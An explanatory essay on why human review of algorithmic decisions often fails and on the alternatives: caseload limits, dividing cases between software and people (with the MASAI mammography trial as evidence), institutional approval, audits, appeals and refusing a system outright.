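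The EDPS cites research in which people who saw a system fail during training showed less automation bias afterwards, but does not report how much planted threats improve detection at work. An agency that tries this should compare reviewers who get planted files with reviewers who don't, and check both groups' real cases.

### Overrides without penalty

Reviewers may have the formal power to override a system's decision but be afraid to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change a person's category. But according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

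Promising caseworkers that they won't be punished for an honest override would not make them more accurate. The caseworker who confirms every ordinary flag does so because she would get into more trouble for clearing a fraudulent claimant than for accusing an honest one. The promise would remove that incentive. But if she feared both mistakes equally, she would do best to clear anyone who was probably honest. About 75% of the flags are false, so unless she had time to investigate, she would clear everybody, including all 160 fraudulent claimants.

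An agency also cannot ignore overrides altogether, since about 90% of the bail judges made worse choices than the software. It could judge reviewers by their results over many cases, including planted ones, rather than by whether a particular override turned out badly. It could also ask for the same short explanation whether they accept or reject the software's output, so that accepting is no longer easier.

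### Limiting caseloads

Most of these measures depend on reviewers having enough time. If an agency receives 1,000 cases a week and wants reviewers to spend ten minutes on each, it needs about 167 hours of review a week. At 30 hours of file work per reviewer, that takes six reviewers. If the agency hires only two, they have 3.6 minutes per case, even if it tells them to spend ten.

Of the other measures, reviewing fifty planted files a week would take about 8 hours, and getting second opinions on 212 disagreements would take 35. That brings the total to 210 hours, or seven full-time reviewers, not counting calls to employers.

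In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with a background in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about looking for mistakes the AI was prone to make, or concentrating on borderline grades. These are impressions from four small workshops, but they suggest that reviewers with too little time should check some cases properly and skip the others.

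A limit on caseloads makes most sense if reviewers use the extra minutes to find new information, and not to reread the file.

### Dividing cases between people and machines

An agency that cannot properly review every case can let software handle some and give people the rest. Sterz and colleagues describe one way to do this. The software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with, say, 95% probability. If the set has only one answer, the software applies it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them.

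The best evidence for dividing the work comes from breast screening. Many programmes have two radiologists read every set of images, but *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points out that most of the hundreds of images they read each week show no cancer. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to this standard method or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

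Using AI to support mammography screening reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which concern cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

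| | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed at screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20% in missed cancers, and it did. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the plausible range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not establish a decrease. The phrase "fewer missed cancer cases" in Lund University's headline therefore overstates the result.

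The evidence for the rise in cancers found is stronger, but the rise is harder to interpret. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, while missed cancers fell only from 93 to 82. Without AI, therefore, most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some may have grown too slowly ever to do harm, and the trial's follow-up was too short to tell.

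A radiologist read every examination in MASAI, so the trial supports using software to decide which examinations need a second reader, but not leaving cases to software alone. Its results also apply to only one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested that version and a newer one on past Norwegian screening data. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Both gave the top score to only about 45% of the cancers that screening had missed, so under MASAI's rule only one radiologist would have read most of those examinations.

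Agarwal and colleagues argue for letting software decide some cases by itself. The AI in their experiment was more accurate than 78% of the 227 radiologists who diagnosed chest X-rays. Its predictions still did not help the radiologists on average, because confident predictions improved their diagnoses and uncertain ones made them worse.

The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of what they had seen for themselves. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, then sees a shadow that is three times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. This triples the odds and raises the probability to 75%. If an AI reports the disease because of the same shadow, she has learned nothing new. But if she counts its report as separate evidence of equal strength, she triples the odds again and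 arrives at 90%.

Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, reached a similar conclusion from an online fact-checking experiment. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people those where it was uncertain. Showing people the AI's prediction as well added almost nothing.

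Seeing a patient's clinical history did help the radiologists, so they could use information the AI lacked. In an interview with MIT IDE, a digital economy research group, Moehring suggested either training people to combine evidence better or training AI to focus on what people overlook. If neither works, people may lose their role in these decisions as software improves. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that if people ignore the overlap between their information and the AI's, a good enough AI will do better alone than any person it assists. If people combined the information correctly, they would always improve on what the AI could do alone.

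The radiology software dates from 2019, and a newer system should probably handle a larger share of the cases. The gains from dividing cases between AI and radiologists may be modest. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reanalysed data from 159 of the radiologists and chose the AI, the radiologist or both for each case. Even if the radiologists' time cost nothing, this improved on using the best single method for every case by only 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. As their time became more expensive, the best policy was to use the AI for every case.

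### Who decides which cases are easy

Dividing cases works only if the software can flag the outputs that are likely to be wrong, and this can depend on details that managers never see. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics. She tried eight reasonable setups, for instance with and without examples, and all were right about 70% of the time. But when she sent outputs scoring below 0.99 to a person in every setup, the share for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

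A manager could not have told from the accuracy figures alone that one setup needed about 45 times as many reviews as another. Yorke's scores were not proper estimates of how likely an answer was to be right, but an agency could easily mistake them for that. Running several versions and reviewing only their disagreements would not be safe either, because on 191 questions all eight versions gave the same answer, which differed from the human coders' label.

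*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) studies content moderation in which people set limits, before deployment, on what a model may decide. A benefits agency could similarly let software approve claims but never refuse them or accuse anyone. In the earlier example, it would pay the 9,350 unflagged claims automatically and have people investigate the 650 flagged ones. At half an hour each, the investigations would take 325 hours, compared with 1,667 hours to spend ten minutes on each of the 10,000 claims. The agency would pay 40 fraudulent claims, some of which a person might have caught. It would also need a legal basis for letting software make decisions alone.

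Unlike a confidence score, this rule accounts for who is harmed by a mistake. Software can give a high confidence score to a wrong decision about a fruit picker with irregular pay, and she would rather have a person look at her claim than have the agency save ten minutes.

### When a promise of review licenses a faulty system

So far, these measures take the system itself for granted. Green objects that laws on human oversight do the same. His first criticism, that reviewers mostly cannot do what policies expect of them, leads to a second about what such policies allow:

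1. A policy lets agencies use a risky system if a person reviews its output.
2. Reviewers cannot reliably catch the system's errors.
3. The review therefore makes the system acceptable without making it safe.
4. Agencies end up using faulty systems that they should have repaired or rejected.

Watson for Oncology fits this pattern, at least as the EDPS describes it. Its suppliers relied on doctors to notice bad recommendations. The EDPS adds that organisations may test their software less thoroughly if they expect a reviewer to catch the remaining errors.

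The argument is weaker where reviewers do catch errors, as the call screeners in Allegheny County did when a glitch distorted the scores they were given. It also depends on what the agency would have done without the policy. The promise of review does harm if the agency would otherwise have dropped the system, but a poor reviewer may be better than none if the agency would have used it anyway. Green's criticism is most convincing for controversial systems, because promising human review can win the agency a political argument it might otherwise have lost.

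Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, name this kind of promise by analogy with greenwashing. Humanwashing means using phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system look good without saying what the person does. They trace the phrase to engineering, where a loop is a path that returns to its starting point. Sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions to a machine, and the sensors register the result. A person can take part by steering the machine remotely. A loan decision has no such path. In everyday speech, keeping someone in the loop only means keeping them informed, so the phrase can suggest control when a person only receives information.

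*Humanwashing* recommends asking whether the person is involved while the system is learning or while it is making decisions, what effect she is supposed to have, and whether there is evidence of that effect. This advice is more useful than replacing the metaphor, which would not help anyone whose loan a bank has wrongly refused. The paper doesn't measure how common humanwashing is, but an agency that cannot answer these questions probably should not be reassuring the public.

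### Institutional oversight

Green proposes an alternative, institutional oversight, under which agencies must answer such questions before they use an algorithm. It has two stages. First, the agency justifies in writing why it should use an algorithm for a given decision. It may not use one that violates fundamental rights, does not suit the decision or is untrustworthy, even with human review. If the agency plans human review, it must show evidence that the review works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. Second, the agency publishes the justification, and it cannot use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved the justification.

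Green's proposal would reverse the burden of proof. At present, a claimant usually has to show that a reviewer failed her. The agency would instead have to show that its reviewers succeed, before she made a claim.

Such evidence is expensive. Even the Colorado trial, with its thousands of children, was barely large enough, and a small town could never run one like it alone. The town could rely on results from elsewhere, but a good result in one office does not guarantee the same in another. A reasonable compromise would be for agencies to share the large trials and each run a cheaper local check, for example with planted files.

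The agency also cannot fully test a system in real work without using it, so it would need approval for a limited trial first. The two child-protection trials each ran for more than a year, so a careful agency might wait two years before it could use a system everywhere. If the Colorado score prevents a fifth of injury admissions, some children would be hurt during such a delay. Under Robodebt, the same delay would have spared hundreds of thousands of people. An agency does not know in advance whether its system will help or harm people, which is a reason to start with a trial and to require more evidence for systems that can do more damage.

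Lack of expertise is a problem for everyone who has to judge the justification. The Dutch city could not even give an error rate for its own welfare program. Official guidance helps only partly. Yorke examined 37 UK and EU documents and found that they call for testing and oversight but often let organisations choose the measures and thresholds.

Outside experts can't help an agency that doesn't want their help. Before Ofqual released its grades, the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, but the regulator responded with non-disclosure agreements and engaged only to a limited extent.

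The proposal is most vulnerable to capture, in which the organisations under review gain control of the process. The agency writes its own justification, often with help from the company selling the software. The cabinet proposal for Robodebt left out income averaging, and a published justification by the same officials might have left it out too. Public approval is only a partial safeguard, because most of the people who approve a benefits system will never claim benefits.

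The EDPS describes a proposal by the researcher Johann Laux that could make capture harder. Laux designs institutions on the assumption that overseers may be biased or self-interested. Auditors and review panels would serve limited terms, several people or bodies would decide together, and affected people could challenge the overseers' decisions in court. Adding benefit recipients to the panel would help narrow the gap between those who approve a system and those who live with it. These measures only work if outsiders can see the actual rules, so an agency should have to give the panel its software and test data as well as a report.

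The evidence behind an approval may also no longer apply after the supplier updates the software or the agency changes a threshold, so somebody has to keep checking.

### Audits, appeals and refusal

Other safeguards catch failures that a reviewer of single cases cannot see, and each has its own blind spot.

| Safeguard | What it can catch that case-by-case review misses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
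| Approval before use | A system that is unlawful or unsuited to the decision, or a review process that nobody has tested | Problems that appear only in use or after an update |
| Audit of outcomes | Higher error rates for some groups, a badly chosen threshold, reviewers who add mistakes | A wrong rule, if the auditors apply the same rule |
| Contestation | Facts and legal arguments that officials had not considered | Mistakes about people who do not complain |
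| Refusal to use the system | All the mistakes the system would have made | Mistakes by the officials who decide instead |

An auditor who looks at 5,000 files together can tell whether the software wrongly flags migrants twice as often as other claimants, which a caseworker who sees ten files a day cannot do. The auditor must find out the truth about a random sample of cases, including unflagged ones. Recording how often reviewers agree with the software is not enough, though outside auditors did this for VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence and that police followed in 95% of cases.

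An audit of a small sample can miss rare mistakes. If a fault affects 1% of claims, a random sample of 200 has about a 13% chance of including no affected claims, while for a sample of 500 the chance is below 1%. The EDPS also points out that auditors usually find mistakes after the harm is done, and that people outside the sample may never learn of mistakes in their own cases. When an audit finds a fault, the agency should therefore have to look for everyone affected.

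Letting people challenge decisions can expose a wrong rule, as the Robodebt appeals did. It brings in knowledge from outside the agency, which is a great advantage over an audit the agency designs itself.

The weakness of relying on individual complaints is that agencies can settle them without changing the rule behind them. The EDPS recommends using complaints to find patterns of error, correct the system and tell people what has changed. A stronger version would require an agency that loses an appeal over a general rule to reopen every decision based on that rule, and would require tribunals to publish such rulings. Reopening decisions would be expensive, so agencies would have a good reason to check their rules beforehand.

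Organisations should reject some systems outright instead of relying on audits and appeals. The EDPS argues this for systems that have no sound scientific basis or conflict with fundamental rights, and gives emotion recognition in recruitment as an example. Having a recruiter review each result cannot fix such a system. If a person's face does not show whether she would be good at the job, the recruiter cannot correct a score based on it.

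Refusing an algorithm has drawbacks too, because somebody still has to make the decisions. A court that rejected the mid-Atlantic bail tool would have left the decisions to its judges, most of whom made worse ones than the tool did. Green does not want governments to give up algorithms entirely, and an agency that considers refusing one should compare it with what its staff would do instead. Robodebt would easily have failed that comparison, because it billed people based on income they had not earned. The compliance officers whose checks it replaced did not do this, although they presumably missed many real overpayments.
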